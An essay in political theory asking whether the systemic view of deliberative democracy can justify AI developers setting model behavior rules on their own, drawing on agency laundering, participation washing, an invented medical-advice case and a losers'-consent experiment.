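# Can the systemic view of deliberation excuse AI developers' unilateral decisions?

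## What is a deliberative system, and who sets the rules for AI behavior?

The systemic view of deliberation is a position in democratic theory. Its supporters judge how well people reason together about public matters by looking at a whole society, including its parliaments, newspapers, protest movements and dinner-table arguments, and not only at individual meetings. They developed the view for nation states and international politics, but it is now relevant to a handful of companies too, because the developers of large AI models write their own rules for how the models should behave, and people who had no say in the rules live with the results. A developer could claim that its rules are publicly grounded by pointing to the debate about AI across society. Whether the systemic view would support that claim depends on what its theorists mean by deliberation and what they require of a system.

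### Legitimacy through mutual justification

Deliberative democracy began as a theory of when laws bind the people who live under them. Dean (2023), in *Deliberating Like a State*, traces it to dissatisfaction with thinner accounts of democracy. A majority vote adds up interests that people bring from outside politics, and the early deliberative democrats denied that this was enough to make a decision legitimate. The philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed instead that a decision is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals".

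Owen and Smith's *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn* (2015) states the core idea a little differently. The legitimacy of institutions, laws and policies rests on free and equal citizens justifying them to one another through actual deliberation. Cohen's "could", by contrast, leaves room for an agreement that nobody has reached. The difference matters to anyone who decides on behalf of others, since it is much easier to assert that people would accept a rule than to let them argue about it.

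Deliberation, in the demanding sense that matters here, is an exchange of reasons among people who treat one another as equals and aim at a shared judgment about what to do. *Deliberative Democracy*, the introduction by Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) to the Oxford handbook on the subject, defines it more broadly as any mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. The editors keep this definition thin so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction in terms. It helps an observer identify deliberation, but it does not settle whether the outcome binds anyone. When the editors describe the democratic ideal, they return to people who meet with equal status and mutual respect and then decide on the policies that will affect them.

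The ideals of deliberation have shifted over the decades, though nobody has seriously challenged mutual respect or the absence of coercion. Theorists once understood equality as equal influence, but many now understand it as an equal opportunity to influence, because a good argument ought to move people more than a bad one. Personal testimony and storytelling have joined formal argument as ways of raising a relevant consideration. Consensus is no longer the only acceptable result, and a discussion that ends in a clearer disagreement and a vote can count as a success. Bächtiger and colleagues stress that all of these ideals are aspirations. No forum meets them in full, just as no election gives every citizen equal power, so whether a shortfall discredits an institution depends on how large it is and what excuses it.

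### From the single forum to the system

Cohen's formula suggests one body of citizens who talk until they agree. Dryzek (2017), in *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*, identifies scale as the obvious obstacle. Millions of people cannot deliberate face to face, so in any real forum a few have to stand in for the rest. Some theorists look to legislatures, others to constitutional courts, and many to mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on an issue with balanced information and a facilitator. Mini-publics include citizens' juries, with perhaps 15 to 20 members, and citizens' assemblies, with 150 or more, and almost all are only advisory.

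Dryzek collects evidence that each kind of forum is good at some parts of deliberation and poor at others. One study compared an online discussion among Swiss citizens with a parliamentary debate on the same immigration question. The parliamentarians justified their positions far better, while the citizens showed more respect for positions they did not share. Another study compared a German citizens' conference on embryonic stem cell research with a debate in the Bundestag. The citizens answered one another, while the members of parliament mostly read out prepared statements. These few European cases are limited evidence, but they fit the incentives of politicians, who have strong reason to make a good case and little reason to change sides when their party expects loyalty.

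Dryzek illustrates a way out with the jury trial. No one expects the lawyers to weigh both sides fairly or the jurors to make speeches. The court separates arguing from judging and connects them by a procedure. Perhaps a democracy can also divide the labor of deliberation.

Several theorists had been moving toward that idea for some time. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in English in 1996, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described democracy as running on two tracks. People form opinions in the informal public sphere, and their representatives form a collective will and make law in parliaments and other formal bodies. Much depends on how views pass from the public to the people who decide, a process later writers call transmission.

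Jane Mansbridge, an American political theorist, introduced the term "deliberative system" in a 1999 essay on everyday talk. She thought her colleagues focused too much on official forums. She wanted them to include ordinary conversation about things the public ought to discuss, such as social norms that no parliament will ever vote on, and ways of speaking that are nothing like a seminar. She also proposed judging deliberation by whether the system as a whole reflected respect, consistency and open-mindedness, even if some individual exchanges did not.

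Robert Goodin took the division of labor further. In his model of distributed deliberation, the virtues of deliberation are spread across several institutions, none of which has them all. He illustrates it with a stylized sequence from representative democracy: a party's caucus room, a debate in parliament, an election campaign, and the bargaining after the election. None of these stages would pass as good deliberation, but Goodin claims that all the virtues can still appear somewhere in the sequence if the stages come in the right order and work well together. He contrasts this with a "unitary" model, in which one group of people shows all the virtues at once.

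### The 2012 Manifesto

Mansbridge and seven co-authors (James Bohman, Simone Chambers, Thomas Christiano, Archon Fung, John Parkinson, Dennis Thompson and Mark Warren) tried to combine these strands in a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), a volume meant to show that the deliberative ideal could work on a large scale. Owen and Smith call the chapter the Manifesto, which is a convenient name for it. It starts from the premise that no single forum, however well designed, could have enough deliberative capacity to legitimate most of a democracy's decisions.

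"A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy" defines a system as a set of distinguishable, somewhat interdependent parts that form a complex whole. Some parts must do work that others cannot do as well, and a change in one part must bring about changes in some of the others. In a deliberative system, people deal with political conflict and solve problems by talking: they argue, demonstrate, express and persuade. In a good one, persuasion that raises relevant considerations replaces suppression, oppression and thoughtless neglect. The paper proposes judging the whole system in addition to its parts, so a part remains open to scrutiny even when the whole is doing well.

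They sort the talk into four arenas:

- the binding decisions of the state, both in law and in how officials carry the law out;
- activities that directly prepare those decisions, such as a committee hearing;
- informal talk about those decisions, such as an argument at work over a tax bill;
- formal or informal talk about matters of common concern that nobody intends the state to decide, such as how couples should share housework.

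A company's rules for its own product would not count as binding decisions of the state. If they fit this scheme at all, they are probably among the matters of common concern that people settle outside the state.

The system also has three functions, and its success is measured by how well it performs them. The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions based on facts and on real consideration of the reasons for and against. The ethical function is to promote mutual respect, so that citizens are treated as people who take part in governing themselves and not merely as people whom others govern. The democratic function is to include, on equal terms, the many voices and interests that an issue affects. Stone, a critic from within the field, observes that theorists of deliberative systems have equated the democratic function almost entirely with inclusiveness. He thinks this leaves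 out popular sovereignty, the idea that the people should rule. Stone is addressing the debate about mini-publics, but his point applies more widely, because a discussion can include many voices without giving any of them control over the decision.

Owen and Smith see a large step between Mansbridge's 1999 essay and the 2012 chapter. In the essay, "system" was mostly a reminder that deliberation takes place amid other kinds of talk, which can help or harm it. In the chapter, the whole body of talk itself deliberates, and practices that aren't deliberative at all can count as working parts of the system. That step exposes the systemic view to the charge of concept stretching, which means widening a concept to cover so many cases that it no longer distinguishes between them.

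*What is a deliberative system?* points out that the systemic turn made deliberative democracy more realistic but also obliges researchers to study how the practices in a system relate to one another. Theorists therefore have to do more than list the places where people are talking.

### Dryzek's seven components

John Dryzek, an Australian political theorist, has given the most detailed account of those relations. It builds on Habermas's two tracks and has seven components. A plan for a new airport runway can illustrate them all.

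- Private sphere: two colleagues argue over lunch about whether the extra flights are worth the noise.
- Public space: newspapers, campaigners, business groups and residents fight the question out in the open.
- Empowered space: parliament votes on the runway.
- Transmission: residents submit evidence to the parliamentary committee, or protest until some of its members take up their case.
- Accountability: the minister has to defend the decision at a public hearing, and voters can throw the government out at the next election.
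- Meta-deliberation: an inquiry asks whether people under the flight path ever had a fair hearing, and parliament changes the planning procedure as a result.
- Decisiveness: the vote settles the matter, and no foreign lender or investor can quietly reverse it.

Two key parts of a deliberative system are public space, where opinions form, and empowered space, which produces binding decisions. How well the system works depends heavily on communication between them. Dryzek asks whether the system as a whole is authentic, inclusive and consequential, where "consequential" means that deliberation must affect what decision-makers do.

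Burall (2015) applied Dryzek's scheme to British democracy in *Room for a View*, written for Involve, a charity that promotes public participation. Dryzek names elections as the most important way of holding power to account and mentions no other. Burall adds ombudsmen, courts and public hearings, as well as the transparency and whistleblower protection they rely on. He also finds Dryzek vague about how a system would examine itself. He wants transmission between the public and decision-makers to run in both directions because, in Involve's experience, public debate often goes wrong when people do not know what constrains decision-makers.

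In this scheme, the empowered space need not be a parliament. Burall notes that one motive for developing the systemic approach was the growth of international governance, where networks of officials, businesses and campaign groups make decisions with no elected body above them. Dryzek and Bohman both separate the deliberative system from the state for this reason. This separation makes it at least possible to ask whether a company meeting room could be an empowered space.

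### Behavior rules and the people who write them

Behavior rules are a developer's written norms for how its AI models should act. They cover, for example, which dangerous requests a model should refuse, whose instructions it should follow when the developer and a user disagree, and how it should handle questions that divide the public. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, although the public never ratified it. Both companies use these rules in training, so the rules shape a model's behavior before anyone uses it.

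Staff at each company draft the text, and the company adopts it. Outsiders comment, and both companies have run projects to collect the public's views, but no outside body has to approve the rules before they take effect. Within the limits of the law, the companies have unilateral power over the text, meaning that no one outside can stop them from making, changing or ignoring a rule.

It is fair to question whether developers setting rules for AI raises a problem of legitimacy. Companies routinely make rules for their products, and carmakers aren't generally expected to justify their dashboard designs to the public. Someone who dislikes one model's rules can often use another. Bächtiger and colleagues offer some support to both sides. They say that deliberative theory can apply to the inner workings and outside influence of private firms. But they also propose a sliding scale for voluntary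 associations, in which a group should be more internally democratic the closer it comes to taking part in decisions that the state will enforce. Where that role is slight, they see good reasons to let the group govern itself. Since AI developers do not enforce law, a developer could argue from this scale alone that it should be left to govern itself.

The comparison with the carmaker weakens, though, as people come to rely on AI models to find information, write and make decisions. A rule about what a model will explain, or which side of a dispute it will present as settled, then affects many people besides the customers who chose the product, such as a pupil whose school chose the software or a job applicant whose letter a model reads first. Neither can switch to a competitor. When deliberative democrats asked for justification among equals, they had in mind such effects on people who had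 no part in the choice, though they were thinking of rules made by a legislature.

"Legitimacy" can mean two things in this argument. Normative legitimacy is whether a decision-maker has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it does. Bächtiger and colleagues separate the two in discussing what would happen if a mini-public made binding decisions. The normative problem is that the other citizens did not select its members, cannot demand an explanation from them and cannot punish them. The perception problem is that most citizens have hardly any experience of being represented by people drawn by lot, so they might not accept the result however good it was. Familiarity might resolve the public's doubts, but it would not make the members accountable.

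A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot supply normative legitimacy. A developer might publish polls in which most users say they trust its rules, yet be unable to tell a citizen what right it had to write them. Conversely, a company might submit its rules to a fair and demanding public process but gain little perceived legitimacy because hardly anyone hears about it. Burall gives a reason to watch the first case more closely. Public bodies usually commission, frame and run citizen participation exercises themselves, and he warns that these can become a management tool for securing legitimacy, because participants have almost no means of challenging the organizer from inside.

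Some authorities have gone further and promised in advance to follow whatever a mini-public decided. Bächtiger and colleagues point out that in all of these cases the authority kept its legal power to decide throughout. An elected government that makes such a promise can cite its election as the source of the power it promises not to use, but a company would have to cite some other source.

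## How can scattered public debate become cover for a company's own decision?

The public argument about AI is the easiest source of legitimacy for a company to cite, because it is large and already under way, so nobody has to organize it. Companies also have the vocabulary to cite it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that firms now commonly hold up public participation as an aspiration, and that their efforts to collect public input lean heavily on deliberative theories of democracy. A developer that mentions public debate may only be telling people what influenced it, but it could also launder its own decision by presenting it as the product of that debate, so that people stop asking the company for its reasons.

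### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that people can obscure their responsibility much as money launderers obscure the source of illegal cash by mixing it with a legitimate business's takings. On their account, being morally responsible for an outcome means owing other people an explanation of one's reasons and intentions. Someone launders agency by bringing in a tool, a committee or a procedure and letting it obstruct that explanation.

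They give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies. The chair has the authority to do it alone but wants to avoid angering the colleagues who teach the subject. So the chair hands the decision to a committee and fills it with people who want the subject gone. When the colleagues complain, the chair replies that the committee decided.

From this case they draw five conditions. An agent launders its agency when:

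1. it is morally responsible for some domain;
2. it ensures that some other process, person or entity has a causal role in what happens there;
3. it ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other party does;
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself;
5. as a result, it fails to account adequately for events it is responsible for.

This is a wrong and not just ordinary delegation because the chair fails to give an account. Suppose a different chair also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee would vote against it, but delegates out of a sincere belief in departmental democracy. The result is the same and just as predictable, but this chair only has to explain the decision to delegate, and can do so honestly.

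Rubel and colleagues use the ride-hailing company Uber as a real case. Uber's fares go up when passengers outnumber drivers, and its app tells drivers when it expects such a "surge". Drivers who respond add to the supply, so the higher fare may vanish before they pick anyone up. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call this laundering, because Uber designed the pricing, defined what counts as a surge and sent the messages that brought the drivers out. But a company can also use its power questionably without laundering anything. Uber reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, which may be manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues don't count it as laundering because Uber openly describes it as a way to keep people driving.

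### From software to public debate

Kalanick's market already resembles a public debate more than a computer program, since it consists of many people's separate choices. Rubel and colleagues report that several people asked them whether large social processes could be a means of laundering, with the Brexit referendum of 2016 as the obvious candidate. David Cameron, the prime minister who called it, later pointed out that he had promised the vote in a manifesto and that parliament had legislated for it. Rubel and colleagues let readers decide whether this adequately explained his own role. In *The Responsibilities of Agents* (2021), a later version of the argument, they answer the general question with "Perhaps so" and warn that it raises hard problems about who caused what. They say more firmly that the means of laundering can be people and need not involve technology.

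The chair appointed the committee and Uber built the pricing system, but no developer creates a society's argument about AI, and that argument may have had no effect on the rule in question. Read literally, the definition would then not apply, because the developer would not have given the debate any causal role. But a chair who invents a committee meeting misleads colleagues at least as badly as one who packs a real committee. To cover public debate, the definition should require only that the other process *appear* to have produced the decision. Laundering, in this sense, is presenting one's own decision as the product of another process so that others do not demand an account of it.

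Public debate also makes better cover than software in some ways. An auditor can test a program, and a committee has members, minutes and a vote. But a debate across society reaches no decision, and nobody is entitled to speak for it if a company misreports it. It contains nearly every view, so a developer can find support in it for almost anything. A company that hides behind public debate also borrows something closer to consent, instead of the reputation for accuracy it would get from software.

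Even objections can add to a company's cover, since each critical article is further evidence that people are debating. In *Beyond the Façade* (2025), the human rights lawyer Jonathan van Geuns makes a similar point about official consultation, writing that audits and assessments of AI turn criticism into unthreatening reports, which are then presented to the public as evidence of action. The essay is a polemic and names no company, so it is better evidence of what critics fear than of what developers have done.

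### The argument, premise by premise

A developer that wanted to rest its behavior rules on public debate could argue as follows:

1. Society is debating how AI models should handle some question.
2. That debate forms a deliberative system.
3. The developer is part of the system and heard the debate.
4. Therefore, the developer's decision carries the system's legitimacy.

This argument is a reconstruction, and companies may not have stated it so bluntly. It is disputable whether such a debate forms a deliberative system, but even if it does, the conclusion doesn't follow. The developer needs four further steps to reach it, and each of them can fail even when all three premises are true.

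People can argue for years without reaching anyone who writes the rules, which is why Dryzek treats transmission as a separate component. Paying customers, journalists and researchers can also get a developer's attention in ways that a patient or a school pupil cannot. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) criticizes work on democratic input to AI because it tends to imagine one generic public and overlooks the difference between a dominant public and marginalized "counterpublics". It adds that research on methods focuses almost entirely on the period before release. This gap matters because many of the people a rule harms will find out only once the model is in use.

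A developer can read every word of a public debate and change nothing, so its claim to have "heard" the debate doesn't show that the debate influenced its decision. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in city planning. When a city requires a public workshop before it issues a permit, experts may hold the workshop and then disregard what people asked for. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a forum post, calls this "input without power" and says that public feedback often ends up as market research.

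Partial listening is harder to detect. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which draws lessons from eight participatory AI projects, warns that organizations can adopt some of a community's input while keeping control of the agenda. A developer could adopt only the suggestions it already favored and still truthfully say that it had adopted suggestions from the public. The public had influence only if different arguments could have led to a different decision.

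Even if public debate changes a company's rule, it doesn't give the company the right to set that rule. A judge may change her mind about a point of law after reading an essay, but her right to decide the case comes from her appointment. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a study of automated decision systems, finds that theorists often confuse the right to decide with public acceptance, or with other good qualities such as fairness, accuracy and expertise.

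Some of the conditions that would give a company that right are plainly missing. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that democratic legitimacy depends on citizens being able to revoke their consent and to shape what happens next. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* emphasizes contestability, which here means that affected people can actually challenge a decision and have it changed or withdrawn. Members of the public who persuade a developer to change a rule have no power to reverse that change later.

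Even a deliberative system that works very well can contain a decision-maker with no right to decide, just as an excellent hospital can employ a careless surgeon. Mansbridge and her co-authors didn't deny this, since they wanted to judge the parts of a system as well as the whole. They do accept a one-sided part, such as a protest, on the basis of what it contributes to the rest. But protesters press a view that other people can then weigh, while a developer that adopts a rule ends the weighing, at least for its own models. A lively debate gives such a developer more to answer for, because people have raised more reasons for it to address.

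The premises do support a more modest conclusion. A developer that listened to the debate may well know more than one that didn't, and its rule may be better as a result, but this doesn't give the developer the right to impose that rule.

### An invented case: personal medical advice

Consider an invented developer whose behavior rules have let its model give general health information but have told it to refer personal questions to a doctor. The company now loosens the rule. The model may interpret a user's own blood tests and suggest a change in the dose of a medicine. The announcement explains that the change follows a broad public conversation, and it cites:

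- 40 opinion pieces about AI and health;
- a survey of 1,000 users, of whom 58% favored the change;
- a rise in the number of people who bring health questions to the model;
- a similar rule at a rival company.

Even if all of this is accurate, the opinion pieces show little more than that people are arguing. The writers could be evenly split, and many of them might have had hospital software in mind rather than a chatbot that adjusts prescriptions.

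The survey is the best of the four. If the company drew its sample at random, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a majority of users probably did favor the change. But the survey left out people who gave up on the product or never used it, the pharmacist who deals with the mistakes, and the child whose parent measures out the dose. Even among those surveyed, 420 did not favor the change. Respondents also answered alone, without giving or hearing reasons, so the company only added up their preferences, which the early deliberative democrats thought was not enough. And asking whether the model should give such advice doesn't show who people think ought to decide, or how many errors they would accept.

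Rising use is weaker evidence that the public approves of the rule. Some people ask a chatbot about their medicines because they can't get an appointment, and hardly any of them will have read the rule. Sloane and colleagues regard ordinary use of machine learning products as work because it produces data that improves the products, often without users' consent or pay. If they are right, the developer is treating unpaid labor as approval.

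The rival's rule is just another company's decision, and the rival could cite this developer's rule in return. Each company would then have a precedent, although no member of the public took part in either decision.

Suppose the product team settled on the new rule in January because the cautious one was losing customers, and the communications staff gathered the evidence in March. The debate then had no causal role, but the announcement hides the commercial decision by implying that it did, and the word "broad" suggests that the debate was inclusive. The developer is responsible for the result because it wrote the rule and trained the model on it. A doctor who asks why the model may adjust doses is told that the public wanted it, but isn't told the model's error rate, the estimated harm or that the company was losing customers.

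The rule might still be a good one, perhaps because the model rarely errs and many of its users have no doctor. That would not settle the complaint, because Rubel et al. hold that a person can launder agency even when making a permissible decision. Phlogiston studies may deserve to be cut, but the colleagues still have a claim to know who cut it and why.

Suppose instead that the developer announces that it made the decision itself, partly to keep customers. It publishes the error rates, reports the survey with its 420 unconvinced users, and names the executive who approved the change. It has exactly as much unilateral power as before, and the doctor may object to that. But the doctor now knows whom to argue with, and about what. (An outsider who never sees the January discussions would have trouble telling the laundered announcement from an honest one, which is a problem for any standard.)

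### Lying, washing and intent

Laundering can be done entirely with true statements. The chair's colleagues hear, accurately, that the committee decided. The invented developer's four facts are also true, and its change did "follow" a public conversation in the sense of coming after it. People are misled by what they naturally infer from these statements. If the developer had made up its survey, a journalist could expose it by asking for the data, but checking the facts in this announcement would only confirm them.

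Lin (2024) explains in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* that critics use the term "ethics washing" for technology companies that publish ethical guidelines and talk about their commitment to ethics in order to dispel concerns about what they do. These companies vouch for themselves, whereas a company that uses public debate as cover for its decision directs attention to everybody else.

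Participation washing is a closer comparison. Sloane and colleagues brought the warning about it into machine learning from fields such as international development, where powerful agencies had manufactured the consent of local communities. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last meaning a genuine long-term partnership. Organizations can use the appealing language of partnership to describe a brief consultation or unpaid work. The consultation may become laundering if the organizer then attributes its own decision to the participants. But participation washing requires somebody to recruit participants and run the sessions. Laundering through public debate takes less effort, since a developer can cite people who never knew they were taking part and so are unlikely to complain that it ignored them.

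Lin adds the term "democracy washing" for a problem with the phrase "democratizing AI". Companies and others use that phrase for cheaper access, wider involvement in building AI, and public control over its governance. Such a general label may block scrutiny of what a company is doing, because lowering a price and giving up power both sound democratic. Democracy washing can apply to a whole program of activity, while laundering concerns a particular decision and who has to answer for it.

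Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be deliberate. They think that inadvertent laundering fits their definition but that its moral importance needs more thought. In their own examples, however, the chair's purpose is a large part of what separates the sham committee from the democratic one, which is a reason to think that laundering must be deliberate. Intent probably affects how much blame someone deserves, but not whether other people have received the account they were owed. An employee of the invented company who had noticed mainly the articles supporting the new rule might sincerely believe that the public asked for it, but the doctor would still get the wrong reasons.

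### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Using public debate as cover for a decision only helps a company if a display of public opinion can make people more willing to accept that decision. An experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can. The experiment studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept an outcome as legitimate.

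They recruited 181 crowd workers in the United States and varied whether participants gave an interview and whether they saw a visualization. The interview came first and was a 45-minute spoken conversation with an AI interviewer about participants' lives and their views on work. The visualization was a map of other participants, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support a proposal. It included recordings and transcripts of those people's experiences, and the system guided each viewer through three profiles with low, medium and high support. 42 participants had both the interview and the visualization, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the visualization and 47 had neither.

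Every participant voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. Each then saw a simulated decision, which always went against their vote. The researchers had also selected the profiles on the map so that average support matched the announced result. Someone who wanted the $30 wage, for example, saw a crowd that opposed it.

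The visualization had these effects, in standard deviations, among people who had not given an interview:

| Outcome | Effect | 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 | below 0.001 |
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 | 0.06 |
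| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 | 0.32 |

So people trusted the outcome more without liking the policy any better. The interview alone made participants feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on other measures of legitimacy. It also reduced the visualization's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and took losing harder.

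The researchers had a good reason to fix the outcomes, since they wanted to study losing under comparable conditions. But their design also shows that a display of opinion can raise trust even when the opinions have no effect on the decision. Trust rose although no group had decided anything and the crowd had been chosen to fit the result. One participant said they had suspected the vote percentages were not real, but concluded that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. That recording was genuine, but it had no effect on the outcome.

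The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, so it could not have shown that anyone had a right to decide. It was small, the stakes for participants were low, and the results for compliance and feeling heard were borderline. It also did not show which feature of the visualization worked, and it concerned employment policy, so applying it to a developer's rules for AI behavior means extrapolating. Still, a company that published moving testimony from its users alongside a rule it had already decided on would have some reason to expect more trust.

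The researchers also interviewed 22 people afterwards, and several wanted more than a display. One rejected majority support as a reason because it did not address whether the policy was good for business. Others asked for a way to revise a proposal or vote again. Another accepted a duty to honor the result but expected to be able to protest and write letters.

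## Does the systemic view stretch "deliberation" too far?

A developer who claims that public debate about AI forms a deliberative system relies on a broad sense of the word "deliberative". If the word covers almost any exchange of opinions, the claim is easy to make but not very informative. Political theorists were arguing about how broadly to use the word well before anyone applied it to AI companies. Some object only to careless vocabulary, while others think the systemic view gives up something that made deliberation valuable and would not be satisfied by better definitions alone.

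### A jury that only bargains

In 1970 the political scientist Giovanni Sartori warned against concept stretching. Steiner (2008), in *Concept Stretching*, applied that warning to deliberation. He thought the word had become so fashionable that it was turning into a synonym for any kind of talk, and that a concept stretched that far "begins to mean everything and therefore nothing".

His main example was a mathematical model of a jury, which David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen had presented two years earlier as a study of deliberation. Three jurors each receive one private piece of evidence and choose whether to report it truthfully before they vote. Two of them will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while the third needs only two. *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) works through the case in which the two cautious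 jurors have evidence of guilt but the third has evidence of innocence. If the third juror says so, the defendant goes free. The third juror wants a conviction and can get one by lying, because the others will then count three pieces of evidence of guilt.

Steiner, who also co-wrote the 2010 article, saw nothing deliberative in this. The jurors have fixed views about how much proof a conviction needs, give no reasons for those views, and lie whenever it helps them. He would call it strategic bargaining. Bächtiger and colleagues add that the lying juror imposes a private standard of proof on the other two without their knowledge or consent. One person has therefore decided what looks like a joint verdict.

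*In Response to Jurg Steiner's "Concept Stretching"* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2008) replies that telling people to be truthful is only relevant if they might otherwise lie. Their model examines when speakers have an incentive to follow that advice. This is a good defense of the model, but Steiner had already granted that such modeling could be useful, and his objection was to calling it "deliberation".

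Steiner's article helps to show what stretching is, although it doesn't attack the systemic view. It appeared four years before the Manifesto, and its jury is a single small group. Steiner treats deliberation as an ideal that real talk approaches to varying degrees, and he accepts that politicians usually mix it with bargaining, so a parliament that deliberates badly isn't evidence that someone has stretched the concept. The jury in his article is evidence of stretching because it has none of the features that define deliberation.

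### When almost any communication qualifies

The 2010 article extends the warning from one model to a style of theory. Some deliberative democrats follow Habermas's early work and expect people to say what they believe, justify it at length and yield to a better argument. Others also admit rhetoric, jokes and storytelling, care less about sincerity, and look mainly at the effects of the talk. Mark Warren, later a co-author of the Manifesto, was willing to include all activities that "function as communicative influence under conditions of conflict". Bächtiger and colleagues warn that under such broad definitions "almost every communicative act may qualify as 'deliberative' (at least in function)".

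There are decent reasons to look at function. An angry demonstration may be the only way to make other people notice an unpleasant fact, even if nobody in the crowd means to deliberate. Intentions are also very hard to observe. Researchers use the Discourse Quality Index to score debates on seven features, including how fully speakers justify their demands and how they treat counterarguments. It leaves out sincerity because guesses about what speakers really think could distort the scores. Strict standards also favor some speakers. The political theorist Iris Marion Young observed that many academics have mastered a controlled, measured manner that commands authority, and that manner can mislead an audience as badly as shouting can.

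But results are hard to interpret without knowing how people reached them. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig studied how the European Union came to accept members from Eastern Europe. Supporters of enlargement shamed the reluctant governments by reminding them of the pan-European values they had always professed, and they gave way. They may have been responding to pressure, and only wanted to avoid embarrassment, or to reasons, because they had run out of arguments that anyone could defend. Bächtiger and colleagues consider both readings, and the outcome is the same on each.

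Their own solution separates deliberation from what feeds into it. People can examine the moral claim behind an angry protest, but hardly by holding another one. A story or a joke is appropriate early in the process if it supplies missing information, gives disadvantaged people a hearing or builds trust. Later, people should weigh these contributions systematically against one another. The process as a whole may be good enough if at least one stage contains this kind of rational argument.

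So the 2010 warning is compatible with spreading deliberation over several stages, since the remedy does that too. But Bächtiger and colleagues add a condition that Goodin's distributed deliberation lacks, which is that the process should come together at some point, at least in part. A systemic theory that accepted this condition would have a fair answer to the charge that it stretches "deliberation" too far, though a society in which opinions merely accumulate would not meet the condition.

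One of the researchers behind the warning later became less attached to the strict ideal. In their conference paper *Towards a New Deliberative Quality*, Bächtiger and Parkinson criticize researchers for treating deliberation as a single fixed thing that strengthens democracy almost automatically. They point out that its classic core can conflict with other democratic goods. Faults in either the strict or the broad definition don't show that the other is sound.

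In *Rethinking the Systemic Turn in Deliberative Democratic Theory*, Hejny and Andersen (2016) distinguish two meanings of "stretching." A theorist can lower the standard for what counts as deliberating, or keep the standard and allow a good system to contain parts that fall short of it. Hejny and Andersen think Owen and Smith concentrate on the second meaning and that the lowered standard deserves attention as well.

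Hejny and Andersen trace the difficulty to Habermas. He began with people talking face to face, each offering reasons that the other could accept or reject. When he moved on to law and democracy, he wrote of "subjectless forms of communication" that form opinion across a society. Hejny and Andersen find no adequate account of how the conversations connect to this larger process. That process might be the sum of many good conversations, or it might have a rationality of its own that no participant possesses. If they are right, the systemic theorists inherited this gap, but anyone who describes a whole society as deliberating still needs to fill it.

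### A deliberative system in which citizens don't deliberate

Owen and Smith agree that the concept has become too loose, but their main objection would hold even if the concept were perfectly defined. They argue that the dominant versions of the systemic view could judge a society deliberative even though its citizens hardly deliberate with one another.

Goodin's sequence from caucus room to post-election bargaining is their clearest example. In it, the parties present their platforms and the citizens vote, but politicians do all the deliberating. Goodin himself "semi-provocatively" named it "deliberative Schumpeterianism", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described democracy as a competition among leaders for the people's votes.

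According to Owen and Smith, Goodin treats deliberation as an instrument for producing decisions that respond to the relevant reasons, so any other democratic process that produced equally responsive decisions would be equally legitimate. Owen and Smith doubt that the processes are equivalent, because reasoning together does two things that a sequence of separate institutions may not. It lets citizens see themselves as equals who take up each other's standpoints and work toward a common judgment, which gives them a reason to stand by the result. It also creates reasons that nobody had at the start.

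Suppose residents near the proposed airport runway want quiet nights and airport workers want secure jobs. If the two groups talk for long enough, they may work out that a ban on night flights, combined with longer daytime shifts, would suit them both. A minister who collected a written statement from each group would probably not find that solution in either statement. Owen and Smith call this the difference between "we, together" and "we, all", and compare it to Rousseau's distinction between the general will and the will of all.

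Goodin's defenders can say that his sequence is simplified on purpose, and that reasoning together may not be achievable for millions of people. Owen and Smith themselves read the model as a second-best response to that problem. They allow that it may be a sound design for a democratic system, but deny that it expresses the deliberative ideal. Other systemic theorists don't need this defense. John Parkinson, who also thinks in terms of sequences, wrote in 2006 that a deliberative system would be strange if none of its elements met deliberative democratic criteria. He later thought it would be ironic to end up with one in which the public was mostly passive.

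A more common version of the systemic view requires real deliberation among the people who decide. In Parkinson's summary, a system is deliberative to the extent that it enlarges the pool of perspectives, claims, stories and reasons available to decision-makers; these need not come from deliberation, as long as the decision-makers themselves deliberate. This version would help an AI developer most. A company could read widely, collect opinions from many kinds of people, hold thoughtful meetings about its behavior rules, and appear to meet the description.

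Owen and Smith have two objections to this description. First, it treats perspectives as if they already existed, when a society's institutions help to produce them. A reform that generates more perspectives would then count as an improvement even if it had only divided people further. Second, citizens need to be able to deliberate in order to produce good reasons and choose good decision-makers, so a theory has to account for how much they deliberate outside the room where the decision is made. Both objections seem right to me, on logical rather than empirical grounds, and the first is especially strong against a developer if people form their views about AI partly by using its products.

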